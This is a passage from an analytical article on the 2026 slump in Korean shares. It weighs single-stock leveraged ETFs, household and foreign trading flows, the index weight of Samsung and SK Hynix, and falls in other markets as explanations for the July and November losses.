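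The evidence against single-stock leveraged ETFs as the main cause of July's losses is clearer. Trading in them collapsed after regulators restricted access on 31 July. If they had been the main cause, the market should have been much safer afterwards, but it fell 26% in a month and a half, more than in the whole of July.

The funds still had to adjust their positions every day, but those adjustments had probably become smaller. By late October, a unit of the largest Korean fund on SK Hynix had lost almost two-thirds of its value since launch, so the same percentage move in the share required a trade per unit just over a third as large as at launch. New purchases of units would have offset some of this reduction.

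Morris had doubted from the start that leveraged funds had turned investors against Korean shares. Such funds held $33 billion at their peak, but money flowed out of them during the spring rally and came in mostly when the market was falling. This is a good argument against the idea that investors drove the market up by buying the funds and down by selling them. It is less informative about the effect of the funds' daily adjustments.

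The size of the daily moves fits the view that the funds made July's swings larger without causing most of the month's loss. The KOSPI fell by between 5% and 6.2% on each of 5, 6, 20 and 25 November, compared with nearly 11% on 28 July. The rebound was also slower. In late November and early December, the index took six sessions to gain about as much as it had on 31 July alone. The market was still volatile, though, and SK Hynix lost 11% on 25 November.

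Households bought more shares than they sold on the days in November for which figures are known. Their net purchases were 1.59 trillion won on 20 November and 1.4 trillion on the 25th, while foreigners sold 1.13 trillion and 1.9 trillion. Some households may still have been forced to sell while others bought, as in July. But foreigners sold far less on each day than the 4.98 trillion won they sold on 28 July, and the index still fell by 5 or 6%.

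Han said on 20 November that prices had kept falling after good news, such as Nvidia's earnings, which had discouraged most people from buying. Five days later Han thought the "excessive pessimism" of the previous two months was beginning to recede. The six gains that followed support that view, but the fall on 4 December shows that little confidence had returned.

### How Korean was the crash?

Samsung and SK Hynix made up 57.11% of the KOSPI's market value on 25 June. By the morning of 6 November their share had fallen to about 46%, because their combined value had dropped 54.6%, from 4,174 trillion won to 1,894 trillion, according to Park and Jun.

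These figures also give the loss in the rest of the market:

All other companies on 25 June: 4,174 ÷ 0.5711 − 4,174 = about 3,135 trillion won

All other companies on 6 November: 1,894 ÷ 0.46 − 1,894 = about 2,223 trillion won

The other companies had therefore lost about 29% of their value. The two chipmakers accounted for 71% of the market's total loss, as they had in July, so their weight still made the index fall further than most of its members. But a 29% loss is severe, and changing the index formula would not have prevented it.

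Comparisons with other markets are less favourable to Basu's explanation. Sandisk, an American maker of flash memory, was down 36% in late July, according to Axios' *Investors cool on red-hot chip stocks* (2026). SK Hynix lost about as much in July, although Sandisk has no family-run conglomerate behind it and isn't part of the KOSPI. Both companies had earlier made enormous gains from the memory shortage, and Sandisk's shares were still up nearly 300% for the year.

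By November, Korea wasn't always the market that fell furthest. On 20 November, Taiwan's main index lost 6.23%, the KOSPI 5.21% and Japan's main index 4.74%. The Nasdaq fell 10% that week, its worst since 2020, while the KOSPI lost 4.5% between its Monday and Friday closes. This comparison slightly favours Seoul, because its Friday session ended before New York's began. Korean shares had also fallen so far that there may have been fewer nervous owners left to sell.

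Morris's finding of little contagion therefore no longer held. In July, investors who sold Korean chipmakers could find other shares that were rising. But on 4 December, 757 shares fell on the KOSPI and only 127 rose, with carmakers, battery makers and defence companies all lower. The November selling doesn't look like contagion from Seoul, though, because investors in Seoul, Taipei and Tokyo were reacting to the same American news: the elections, Nvidia's change of leadership and the questions about Anthropic's borrowing.
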